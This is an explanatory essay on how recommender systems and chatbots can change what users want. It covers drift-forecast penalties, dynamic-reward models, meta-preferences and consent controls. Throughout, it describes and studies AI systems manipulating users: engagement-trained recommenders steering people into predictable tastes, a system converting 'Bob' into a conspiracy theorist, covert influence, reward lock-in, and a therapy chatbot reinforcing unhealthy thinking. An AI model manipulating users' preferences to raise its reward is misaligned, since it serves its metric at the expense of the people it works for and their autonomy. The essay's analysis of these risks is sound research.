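# Judging AI-Induced Preference Change by Users' Meta-Preferences and Endorsement

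## Forecasting how preferences drift, and asking the user instead

AI systems can change what people want. A recommender system, which picks the videos, songs or posts a user sees next, adapts to the user's choices, and the user's tastes form partly around what it offers. Chatbots and digital assistants can have a similar effect through advice and argument. This is a problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. If a system can change what users want, their satisfaction is weak evidence that it served them well. Designers need some way to tell acceptable changes from manipulation.

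A man might join a video service to watch football highlights and, a year later, spend his evenings enjoying long films about restoring antique clocks, a subject he had never thought about before. This is a preference shift, which here means any change in what a person wants or how he evaluates outcomes, whatever the cause. Most people would want to know more before objecting. He might eventually have found the clock films on his own. He might have been hoping for years to care about something other than football. Or the service may have led him to clocks because people who like clock films click more predictably, which benefits the service but doesn't matter to him.

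There are two broad ways to judge the change. A designer can forecast how the man's preferences would have moved without the service and treat departures from that forecast as suspect, or someone can ask the man what he thinks of the change.

### Penalising departures from a forecast

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of the forecasting approach. It studies recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to maximise long-term engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so this training rewards a recommender for shifting users towards the easier ones. The usual engagement measures don't count the shift itself as good or bad, so a recommender could replace a user's tastes entirely and still score well as long as the user kept clicking.

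The method starts from logs of the items that earlier recommenders showed and what each user picked. The logs don't record preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule that connects preferences to picks. They write a user's preferences at step t as a vector uₜ and the item he picks as a vector xₜ. The dot product xₜ·uₜ is the item's value to him, and his chance of picking an item grows with the exponential of its value. A neural network uses the history so far to predict a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. Training adjusts the network so that these predicted preferences, passed through the choice rule, make the user's actual next pick likely.

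The result is a preference-dynamics model, which predicts how a person's preferences will change under different actions by the system. To predict how a new recommender would affect a user, the designer has it show a list to a simulated user, samples the user's choice, adds the list and the choice to the history, and repeats.

Next the designer needs something to compare the prediction with. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag whatever differs greatly from them, rather than trying to define good or bad shifts. The crudest safe shift is no change at all, but this is a poor baseline because people's tastes change anyway. A better one is how a user's preferences would change if they could see and take in all the available content. No such user exists, so they substitute a recommender that picks items at random. A drift forecast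 is a prediction of this kind, of how preferences would change without the system or under a neutral version of it.

If vₜ stands for the preferences in the drift forecast, the departure from it is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ],

where E is the average over the different ways things might go. In words: take each item the user picked, value it by the preferences he has come to have, subtract its value by the preferences he would otherwise have had, and add up the differences. For the man with the clocks, D is large if he now loves films that would have bored his forecast counterpart. The penalised recommender then trains on a weighted sum of three quantities, which are the value of the picked items by the user's current preferences, by his initial preferences and by the forecast ones. It can still change him, but it gains more from items that all three sets of preferences rate well.

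Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were a single angle, starting near 130 degrees. Around 80 and 270 degrees, the simulated users chose less randomly and so yielded more engagement. Without a penalty, the recommender trained for long-run engagement drove users into one small region. It scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted recommender, but the items it got users to pick were worth −0.08 by their initial preferences. With the penalty, the value by initial preferences rose to 6.21 and the value by the forecast preferences rose from −1.09 to 4.57, while engagement fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though it is almost 30 per cent.

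Some of the improvement is by construction, because the penalised recommender was trained on the same quantities that the evaluation measured. A more informative test was to train against the learned model, without access to the simulated users' true dynamics. Value by initial preferences still rose, from −1.24 to 5.61. Evaluations with the learned model overrated the unpenalised recommenders but ranked the penalised ones higher, as evaluations with the true dynamics did.

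The evidence for this 2022 proposal comes from simulation. The choice was deliberate, because the test required knowing users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people. Later work has modelled shifting tastes in real data. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) follows individual users in a dataset of book choices, including one whose taste for children's books drops sharply. But *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes that line of research as mainly about shifts with outside causes, and less about those that recommendations produce. There appears to be no published trial of the full method, including the penalty, on real users, though a platform could have run one privately.

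### Two complaints

The model of how preferences change may be wrong. Carroll and colleagues expect real users to have more complicated dynamics than their simulated ones, with beliefs about the world mediating changes in taste, and they think capturing this could take far more, and more varied, data. The model's choice rule may also be wrong. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) points out that clicks also reflect an item's position in the list, the way the list frames it, and a pull towards popular items that the recommender may itself have created. A model that treats every click as a sign of taste will therefore count some of the recommender's influence as the user's taste. In the simulations, a worse choice rule also predicted picks less well, so designers can partly check the rule against the picks they observe. But a bad forecast will still miss some harmful changes and flag some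 harmless ones.

The other complaint applies even if the forecast is perfect. Suppose that without the service the man would have watched only football. His love of clocks departs from that forecast, so the recommender is penalized for showing him the films that gave him that interest, even if he considers them the best thing to happen to him in years. Now suppose he would instead have drifted into betting on matches. The recommender would then be penalized for interesting him in clocks but not for leading him to bet, because betting matches the forecast. We can't learn whether he welcomes what did happen by better predicting what would have happened otherwise.

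Three of the four researchers who made the 2022 proposal later addressed this difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which compares eight objectives that a designer might give a system whose users change. One objective scores the system's behaviour by the preferences people would have had without it. They write that a system with this objective gives up the chance to help people improve on their natural drift. This is a large drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, where influencing the person may be the main reason to build it.

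The alternative is therefore to ask users whether they endorse a change in their preferences, meaning that they judge it acceptable or good. But a person can give opposite answers before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper provides a formal model for stating this disagreement exactly.

### A model of a person who changes

The standard model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In each state the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy collects the most reward on average. Throughout, the reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it vary, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

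- a set S of states s of the outside world;
- a set Θ of cognitive states θ, each covering whatever in the person affects how he evaluates things, so beliefs and emotions as well as preferences;
- a set A of actions a open to the system;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every cognitive state θ.

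The transition function depends on both θ and the system's action, so the action can change the person as well as the world. Each reward function also scores every possible step, including those that would happen while the person was in a different cognitive state. Someone can therefore have a definite view today about how the system should treat him after he has changed. A "self" here means the person at one time, with the preferences he holds then. This usage leaves open whether he is literally a different person later.

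Carroll and colleagues think of the numbers in R_θ as what a current technique for learning rewards would return if researchers applied it to the person in state θ, for example by asking him to put a value on each possible step. The numbers will therefore reflect his biases and passing moods, so they don't measure what is truly good for him. Including θ in the description of the world and going back to a single reward function doesn't help, because the designer would still have to decide which θ to use to score each step.

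Their central example is a man called Bob, who has two possible cognitive states, natural and influenced. The outside world never changes. Bob starts out natural. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Conspiracy theories leave him influenced, and doing nothing leaves him natural, whichever state he was in before. A step of conspiracy theories is worth −100 to natural Bob and +100 to influenced Bob. The exact value of being left alone matters less, as long as natural Bob prefers it to the conspiracy theories and influenced Bob does not.

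Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing them. No policy is best under both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur has an incentive to change his preferences. The first step scores −100 because natural Bob is the one reacting, and each later step scores +100 because influenced Bob is. Over three steps, the total is +100. Doing nothing would score as well only if natural Bob valued being left alone at more than 33 per step.

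The inaction policy does nothing at every step, and it has the same role as the random recommender did in 2022. A person's natural evolution is how his cognitive states change over time under the inaction policy. Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing him if it changes that evolution in any way. The definition is neutral, so converting Bob counts as influence, and so does teaching someone algebra. It can also be hard to apply, since a recommender has to show something. In another example, about clickbait, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

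Bob's case leaves nothing to forecast. He is certain to stay natural Bob if left alone, and the model specifies his reactions under every policy, yet the two Bobs still disagree. Carroll and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their examples generally. The difficulty remains even with full knowledge of how people's evaluations change, so it cannot come from uncertainty about them.

A second example tests whether natural Bob's view should count because he is the one who would exist without the system. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she does not want nudges. After exercising, she does want them, even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. Carroll and colleagues describe this case as mathematically indistinguishable from Bob's, with tired Diana in the place of natural Bob. Anyone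 who sides with natural Bob only because the system has not influenced him must therefore side with tired Diana too. Some people will accept that, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her risks paternalism. But many would want to treat the two cases differently, and they cannot justify doing so from the forecast or the scores.

### What a test of endorsement has to settle

Asking the user can supply further grounds, but the test's designer must first make several decisions. One is which version of Bob to ask. The candidates include natural Bob, influenced Bob, the two together, and an imagined Bob who is better informed than either.

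When to ask is partly separate from whether to ask natural Bob or influenced Bob. Natural Bob could give a verdict before the change, but he could also give one in retrospect, because Bob reverts when the system stops. By then he would have lived through the change he is judging.

Bob's answer may also depend on what he is asked about. His views on the videos, on becoming a person who likes them, and on a feed having made him into one can differ. He could be happy to distrust official accounts and still resent how he came to distrust them. The reward functions of a DR-MDP score the system's actions, so they reflect such attitudes only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may help to let reward functions score changes from one reward function to another, so that they explicitly represent meta-preferences, a person's preferences about his own preferences.

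Last, the designer has to decide when a person's answer counts, including what he must know, how much time he must have to think, and what may have influenced him beforehand. For example, Influenced Bob approves of the conspiracy videos because he has watched them, and the designer has to decide whether that disqualifies his approval.

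## What a preference about one's own preferences is

Someone can enjoy a film and wish he didn't. The enjoyment is an ordinary preference, and the wish is a meta-preference. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, sort such cases by whether a person likes something and whether he likes that fact about himself:

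| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A film that someone enjoys but wishes he didn't is a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise, and dislikes that about himself, has a guilty hatred. Someone who finds gossip tedious and is glad of it has a righteous hatred. A recommender that learns only from clicks can distinguish what people like from what they dislike, but not whether they are glad to have those preferences. It can't distinguish between two people who watch the same reality show every night, even if one of them would be relieved to lose interest.

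The table describes a person at one moment, but people also have preferences about what they will like later. Ashton and Franklin call these conative preferences and give the example of one of them, who dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them more because he feels he is missing out on a cuisine. They think conative preferences differ only slightly from the attitudes in the table, but the difference matters when a system can change what people like. A man may be embarrassed by his love of sentimental pop songs and still be sorry to lose it. A recommender that treated his embarrassment as a request to change his taste would take away something he wants to keep.

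A system can go against a conative preference by changing someone in a way he doesn't want, or by keeping him from a change he does want. A penalty based on a forecast of preference drift risks blocking a wanted change, as with the man and his clock films.

People also care about what causes the change. The mushroom hater might welcome a cooking course but object to a month of hidden advertising, even if both would leave him enjoying mushrooms. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this a preference-change preference. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious methods interfere with a person's autonomy because he can't correctly understand why he has the resulting preference. But Ashton and Franklin hold that a person can be manipulated even when he knows exactly how the manipulation works, and they put more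 weight on whether he gave permission.

Franklin and colleagues also count official guidance, such as a draft of the EU's AI Act that would ban harmful subliminal techniques, as a source of preference-change preferences. They conclude that people have strong reason to prefer methods that don't manipulate them. That may be right, but it is a claim about what people ought to prefer. Someone might happily pay a hypnotist to make him like mushrooms. A test of endorsement uses the preferences he actually has, so a designer who forbids hypnosis anyway is applying a different standard.

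### The argument for learning them

Ashton and Franklin argue that users welcome some of the changes a recommender causes, that causal analysis can't distinguish these from the unwelcome ones, and that a recommender must therefore learn users' meta-preferences. They apply this argument to the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022, among other methods. They find the penalty's reasoning promising but object to defining a natural shift as whatever a random list of recommendations would produce. They also object to a method by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, which, like the penalty, doesn't account for whether the user wants the change. This method traces how changing a user's preferences could help the system reach its goal and stops the system from exploiting that path.

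Some preference changes are almost certainly welcome. One person who is glad that a music service taught him to like jazz would be enough to show this, though Ashton and Franklin give no figures on how many changes are welcome. "Welcome" could mean either that he wanted the change beforehand or that he approves of it only now.

The claim about causal analysis depends on how much the analysis includes. If it records only that the recommender caused a shift, it can't show whether the user minded. A fuller analysis would also record that he had searched for introductions to jazz, or that he didn't know the service was steering him. These facts are good evidence about his attitude but don't settle it, because he might have searched on a friend's behalf, and he might not care about being steered. So I would keep a weaker premise, that causal facts can help a system predict what a user welcomes,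 though the prediction is still about his attitudes.

The conclusion that learning meta-preferences is "the only way" to separate the two is close to true by definition if a welcome change just means one the user approves of. The dispute is over whether the user's approval is the right standard. A regulator could ban deceptive methods without learning anyone's meta-preferences, and a doctor might judge a change in diet by its effect on health. There may also be no meta-preference to learn, because most people have probably never considered whether they want to like a slightly different sort of podcast. Ashton and Franklin accept that knowing a user's meta-preferences would not end manipulation, since a recommender could manipulate those too.

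They also claim that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, which would make them a better target for a recommender. In support, they cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) and give the example of a nearby fast-food restaurant, which may change what someone wants to eat now but won't change his wish to be healthy.

The example compares a passing appetite with a general aim, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one preference being about another. An ordinary preference for eating well this year would also last through the restaurant visit. A wish about one's own tastes can be fleeting too. Someone may leave a concert wishing he loved opera and forget the wish by dinner. Ashton and Franklin say that a chronic illness can change meta-preferences, and Franklin and colleagues write that people often resolve conflicts among their preferences inconsistently,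 depending on their circumstances and how the issue is presented. A better test would be to ask the same people every week what they like and what they wish they liked, at the same level of detail, and compare how much the answers change. Ashton and Franklin report no such measurements.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known account of this idea is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some desire. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both always give in. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he takes the drug against his own will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't take it against his will, because he has no view about which of his desires he acts on.

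Frankfurt also separates wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and might make sure he can't. A recommender that learned only that he wanted the craving, and then helped him satisfy it, would be helping him do something he doesn't want to do.

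Richard Jeffrey brought the idea into decision theory in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). Write S for smoking, and A ≻ B for "he prefers A to B". A reluctant smoker then has both

S ≻ not-S

and

(not-S ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ not-S).

A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining but also prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first ranks actions and the second ranks preferences he could have. A theory of rational choice can therefore represent him without treating either preference as a mistake.

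In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen ranks whole orderings of the options. Someone might judge the ordering he acts on to be better than a purely selfish one but worse than the most moral one. Sen calls this a meta-ranking, and it captures differences of degree that the two-by-two table leaves out. Three films have six possible orderings, but ten have 3,628,800, so any meta-ranking collected from a user would in practice have to be incomplete, which Sen allows.

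David George's *Preference Pollution* (2001) explains how people can end up with tastes they would rather not have. A firm can profit by creating such a taste and then selling people what satisfies it. The firm doesn't pay for the harm this does, much as a factory may not pay for its smoke, and the sales look like evidence of good service. Much the same could be true of a recommender that profits from making its users predictable. More recently, *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes that economists use data on second-order preferences to refine their rankings of what makes people better off.

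### Why the higher-order preference should count for more

When a person's desires conflict, the one he endorses may seem to be what he really wants. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who have racist instincts and wish they didn't. Few people would say that a system should favor the instincts over the wish to be rid of them.

But Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks what gives the second-order desire its authority. It is itself a desire, so adding it only increases the number of desires in conflict. If it has authority because the person also wants to have it, that third-order desire needs support from a fourth, and so on without end. If the second-order desire needs no support, it is unclear why the first-order desire needed any.

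Frankfurt had anticipated the regress in 1971. He thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with one of his desires, which would settle the question at every higher level. Watson finds this arbitrary, because Frankfurt only asserts that the regress must stop. Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) with an analogy to arithmetic. Someone checking a sum can reasonably stop once he is confident that further checking would give the same answer. Likewise, a person can stop reflecting on a desire when he has no reservations left and believes that more thought would not change his mind.

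This reply explains how reflection can end without being arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a user who has tapped "I'd like to like this" has reached that point. Frankfurt himself says that people can form their second-order volitions, their wishes about which desire should move them, capriciously and irresponsibly. Confidence is a weak safeguard, since a person may be entirely confident because he has heard only one side.

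Watson himself thinks the important difference is between desiring something and valuing it, which means judging it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. A person can also desire and value the same thing, so Watson distinguishes the two motives by their source and by their role among the person's other aims. This distinction affects what a recommender should ask its users. A teenager may wish he liked a band, but only because his friends like it. He would say yes to "Do you wish you liked this?" but might not to "Do you think this is worth liking?"

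Values can also be poor guides. Watson also describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Both his values and his second-order desires condemn those inclinations, yet many people would hesitate to build a system that helped him get rid of them. Franklin and colleagues add in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. It seems safer for a system to weigh meta-preferences, which clicks don't capture, as one consideration than to let them override other preferences just because they are higher-order.

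### Scoring the change itself

Carroll and colleagues concede that a DR-MDP captures meta-preferences only indirectly, because its reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) leaves out the person's cognitive state before and after the step.

A person can still give a low score to an action he considers underhanded. But the same action may change one viewer and not another, and R_θ must give both steps the same score if the outside world is the same. It therefore can't represent the attitude of someone who doesn't mind advertising as long as it doesn't work on him. The designer could score the action by its average effect, but the score would then mix the person's attitude with a forecast of how easily he is swayed.

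The designer's overall objective can depend on the full history of cognitive states, so it could include a penalty for particular changes. That penalty would express the designer's view, however. To express the person's own view, it has to be part of his reward function:

G_θ = R_θ(s, a, s′) + M_θ(φ → φ′, c).

Here θ is the cognitive state from which the person judges, φ and φ′ are his cognitive states before and after the step, and c is the cause of the change. If he is judging a change he is about to undergo, θ and φ are the same. Keeping them separate lets the model represent his judgment today of a change that might happen next year. M_θ can also be negative when φ and φ′ are the same, as when someone still has a taste he wants to lose. If the cause includes earlier events, such as whether the system told him its plan, the model's state has to include a record of them.

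Suppose a woman dislikes mushrooms and wants to like them. A recipe service can change her taste in three weeks in two ways. In informed tasting, it explains the plan and she cooks one mushroom dish a week, which she scores at −2 each time. In covert exposure, it adds appetising pictures of mushrooms to her feed without telling her, which she scores at −1 a week. Both methods give her the same new taste, and for simplicity we assume she would go on disliking mushrooms if the service did nothing. She values coming to like mushrooms at +10, doing so knowingly at +2, and being secretly influenced at −15.

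| | Informed tasting | Covert exposure | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of experience | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Coming to like mushrooms | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| How it came about | +2 | −15 | 0 |
| Total | +6 | −8 | 0 |

If only the experience counts, the service should leave her as she is. Adding the value of the new taste makes both routes worthwhile, and covert exposure scores higher, 7 to 4. Only her attitude to the cause reverses that order and makes covert exposure worse than leaving her as she is. The drift forecast can't be used to tell the routes apart, because once she likes mushrooms, every mushroom dish she picks departs from the forecast by the same amount, whichever route she took.

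The numbers are invented, and the verdict depends on them. If she scored secrecy at −5, covert exposure would total +2, and a service that couldn't arrange tastings would use it. A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty, so someone who thinks secret influence is never acceptable needs a rule that forbids it.

The extra term could also distinguish Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues have tired Diana score a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. If she wishes she were someone who wanted to exercise, and values that change at more than 110, a single nudge is worthwhile even by her tired standards. Natural Bob presumably doesn't wish to become a conspiracy theorist. If Diana doesn't wish to want exercise either, the extra term doesn't distinguish the two cases.

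The service still has to predict how each action would change the woman's tastes, and how they would change if it did nothing. If she would come to like mushrooms anyway, the tastings may not be worth the trouble. But the forecast for doing nothing now describes one of her options, and she decides how good that option is. Her scores also depend on θ, so a change in her tastes could also change how she feels about secrecy.

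### People who choose their own preferences

Economists have also modelled people who change their preferences themselves. In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A number α between 0 and 1 represents a person's current worldview. If she adopts a new one, α′, she will then choose the action z(α′) that suits it. She picks α′ to maximise

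(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′)).

The left-hand term evaluates her future action using the worldview she would have, and the right-hand term evaluates it using the one she has now. A low λ means she has a flexible mindset and gives little weight to her present worldview. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that with two possible actions she moves to one extreme or the other, depending on which side of a threshold she starts on.

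Suppose an evening of clock films is worth 10α to her and an evening of football is worth 6(1 − α). She starts at α = 0.2, so football is worth 4.8 and clocks 2. If λ is 0.5, becoming a complete clock lover scores 6 and becoming a complete football lover scores 5.4, so she takes up clocks. If λ is 0.8, the scores are 3.6 and 5.04, so she stays with football.

Her preference between the two worldviews comes entirely from how much she would value the resulting evenings. The formula has no separate term for whether she would be proud of a taste or for how she acquired it. With λ at 0, she would choose clocks because loving them would bring her the larger reward. A recommender built to maximise her later satisfaction would steer her towards clocks for the same reason. She would get the same taste either way, so any objection to the recommender's part in it must rest on a preference about what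 caused the taste.

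## Asking before the change

The woman who dislikes mushrooms scored both methods of changing her taste while she still disliked them. If she approves of either method, she gives it prior endorsement, meaning she judges the change acceptable before it happens, by the preferences she has at the time. The best argument for asking at this stage is that the change can't have produced her answer. Someone asked after six weeks of hidden advertising may approve of it because it worked.

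Earlier recommendations from the same service may still have shaped her judgement, and so may the question itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when researchers described its results in terms of survival but not when they described them in terms of deaths. A company that wanted its users to say yes could word the question accordingly.

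Prior endorsement clearly rules out influencing Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system acts for three steps, and natural Bob assigns 0 to each step of being left alone and −100 to each step of conspiracy theories. Constant influence then totals −300 and inaction totals 0, and he rejects every plan in between. Constant influence totaled +100 when the system added up Bob's reactions as they occurred, but if natural Bob scores every step, the system gains nothing by converting him.

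Carroll and colleagues call this the initial-reward objective. If θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, the system maximises the average value of

U = Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The same objective leaves tired Diana on her sofa.

### Consent to a change in preferences

Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender understood how a recommendation would change a user's preferences, it could ask the user, before showing the item, whether they were comfortable with that change. They call this preference-change consent and compare it to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content. They add that a classification doesn't cover the film's effect on the viewer. That is a large difference, because the recommender would have to predict an item's effect on each user, whereas classifying a film only requires watching it.

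They also suggest that a recommender could show users the preferences it currently infers for them. If it has inferred from someone's viewing that he likes 1970s musicals, it could show him the films behind that inference and ask whether they reflect his broader preferences. If he says no, the recommender can treat that viewing as an anomaly instead of a drastic change in taste.

Checking an inference with the user needs no forecast, because the viewing has already happened. It could also stop a small shift from growing, since the recommender would no longer respond to a few musicals by offering dozens more. But it comes too late for any change that the first few caused, and a "no" is hard to interpret. The man may have put the musicals on for his mother, or he may enjoy them and wish he didn't. Dropping them does no harm in the first case, but in the second he may still want to keep watching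 them.

### Why consent needs a forecast

To consent to a change, a person needs a description of its effects. Before the change happens, that description is a prediction, which requires a preference-dynamics model. Ashton and Franklin's proposal assumes this requirement is met, since it begins by supposing that the recommender knows what a recommendation will do. Asking for consent is therefore open to one of the objections to penalising drift, that the model may be wrong. If the service tells the football fan that the clock films will give him a mild new interest and he agrees, he hasn't consented to spending his evenings on them for a year.

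The forecast is used differently here than under the penalty. As with the mushrooms, it describes the options, and the man decides how good they are. He mainly needs to know how the films would affect him, and he is free to prefer that to what would happen without them.

Consent also requires longer forecasts than the proposal suggests, because a single film hardly changes anyone but small changes add up. Suppose each clock film raises the share of evenings that the man wants to spend on clocks by a quarter of a percentage point. If the service asks about each film separately, he can reasonably say yes every time, and after 300 films the share has risen by 75 points. He might have refused if he had been told the total at the start. Asking about every film would also wear him out. So the service has to ask about a whole course of recommendations, which is harder to predict because each recommendation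 depends on how he reacted to the earlier ones.

### Asking about the method, the direction or a trial

A service could ask users about its methods, so that it doesn't have to predict their effects. It might ask, "May we suggest things that people with similar histories enjoyed?" or "May we try to change your mind?" People have views on such questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some of these respondents wanted to make their own decisions, and others wanted the system to be neutral.

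Kanwal and Tran's model can accommodate this kind of consent. They separate the system's action at each step from the interaction structure, which covers how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions set the structure, so they can describe it without knowing what the system will do to a particular user. Kanwal and Tran also treat meta-preferences as constraints that rule out some policies, rather than as scores to add to the others, which would suit someone who wants secret influence forbidden outright.

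But the same method can affect people very differently, so agreeing to it doesn't amount to welcoming the result. Suggestions based on similar viewers may lead one man to clocks and another to conspiracy theories. Some constraints also still require measurement. Kanwal and Tran want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences, but in their model nobody observes those preferences directly. The system has to infer them from what the person does and says, and then someone has to work out how much of the shift the system caused. Asking people which methods they accept works best when they object to the method itself, as with hidden advertising.

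A standing goal asks for less detail than consent to a particular outcome. Suppose a man tells a music service that he wants to come to like opera. The service doesn't need to know how much he will like it or by when, only whether a recommendation moves him the right way. If u is the vector of his preferences and g is a vector pointing in the direction he wants, it needs the sign of

g·(E[uₜ₊₁ | a] − uₜ),

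where E[uₜ₊₁ | a] is his average predicted preference after action a. This is a much smaller demand than predicting a full distribution over his future tastes.

Even the sign of the change can be hard to get right. Four hours of Wagner on the first evening might put him off opera for good. The goal also leaves out side effects, so he could end up loving opera but bored by the pop songs he used to sing with his daughters. Whether his taste moves "the right way" also depends on the baseline. If his interest in opera is already fading, a playlist that slows the decline leaves him liking opera more than he would without it, but less than he does today. The formula above would count that playlist as a failure. To count it as a success, the service needs a forecast of how his taste would change without the playlist.

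The man with the clocks could also agree to a two-week trial, after which the service stops and he decides based on an observation instead of a long prediction. A trial would suit Bob because he reverts when the system stops. But by his own scoring, even a one-step trial would be a loss of 100, so he would need some reason to try it.

Real people may not revert so neatly, and predicting whether they will requires knowing how their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues also analyse models in which a person who has changed can never change back, so any change made during a trial would be permanent. Even agreeing to a trial might start to change a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. Trials are safest for tastes that fade once the exposure stops, but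 consent probably matters least for those changes.

### Controls for stating what one wants to want

Standing goals are the easiest of these to turn into a control. A Radboud University thesis, *What do you want to want?* (2022), simulated such a control before today's language models were available, using T-RECS, a tool for simulating recommender systems. The simulated users gave corrective feedback about how they wanted their preferences to change, and the recommender used it in predicting what they liked. The control changed preferences in the direction the users wanted, but there was a trade-off with accuracy, and both recommendations and preferences became strongly homogenised during the simulation.

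The control has the recommender serve tastes people don't yet have, so some loss of accuracy is expected if accuracy means matching what they like now. The homogenisation is more worrying. Each person could approve of their own change while everyone's tastes became more alike, and asking them one at a time wouldn't reveal this. *What do you want to want?* concludes that the approach is incomplete because it looks only at individual satisfaction. The success of the control is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Any such simulation has to assume how tastes respond to content, so it can show only that the control works if people respond as assumed.

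Later systems let real users state goals in ordinary language. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a term for the user's request to the usual recommender score:

score(u, i, r) = base(u, i) + w·v(u, i, r).

Here u is the user, not the user's preference vector as before, i is an item such as a film, and r is the request. The base score mostly reflects predicted engagement, v estimates how well the film satisfies the request, and w sets how much the request counts. To train v, the researchers had a language model score how well films matched simulated requests, some of which were for personal growth. They then trained a faster model to imitate those scores.

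Carroll and colleagues tested the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each person spent eight minutes with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus a box for written requests. On a seven-point scale, the box raised average ratings of how much control users felt from 4.4 to 5.4, and of satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. Users marked 16 per cent of the recommended films as interesting with the box and 14 per cent without it, not a significant difference. They conclude that the added control doesn't reduce engagement, but a study this small could easily miss a modest drop.

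For preference change, the more important limit is that v doesn't predict how content will affect the user's preferences. If someone asks for films that will help him enjoy slow cinema, v can find slow films that fit the request, but it doesn't estimate whether watching them will make him enjoy slow cinema more. The system assumes that requested content will change preferences in the way the user wants, and a half-hour session can't test that assumption.

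People may also approve a description of their goals and then dislike what they get. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved specifications of their preferences that the researchers had drawn up from interviews, but did not prefer the feeds built from those specifications. The researchers suspected that the specifications listed many wishes without ranking them, and have since added a step in which users set priorities. More encouragingly, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), which studied young adults in the United States, found that ranking by stated preferences could complement ranking by engagement.

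Other users may not have a goal to state. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that controls don't help users who know only that something about their feed feels off. Users who do state a goal may not mean it to last. Choi and Lee (2026), in *Tasteply*, separate stable preferences from those that depend on the situation, and let users steer by moving around a map of them. They found this effective in an exploratory study with only five participants. No study published since 2025 appears to have followed people for months to see whether they came to like what they had asked to like.

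### When the earlier self is a poor judge

Natural Bob gives the answer most people would want, but only because he starts out natural. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when he first uses the system, the same objective favors continuing to show them, because influenced Bob scores three steps of them at +300. If he somehow stopped believing, the system would convert him back and ignore his new objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that the system keeps a person unnaturally attached to one way of evaluating things. Asking him again every month doesn't necessarily help, because the system may be asking influenced Bob each time.

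They describe a less fanciful case in which Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, starts using a therapy chatbot. If the developer trains the chatbot to satisfy Charlie's initial preferences, it may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. A rule that only required the chatbot to get his permission before changing him would be less harmful, since it wouldn't reward the chatbot for encouraging anything, but Charlie might well refuse the help he came for.

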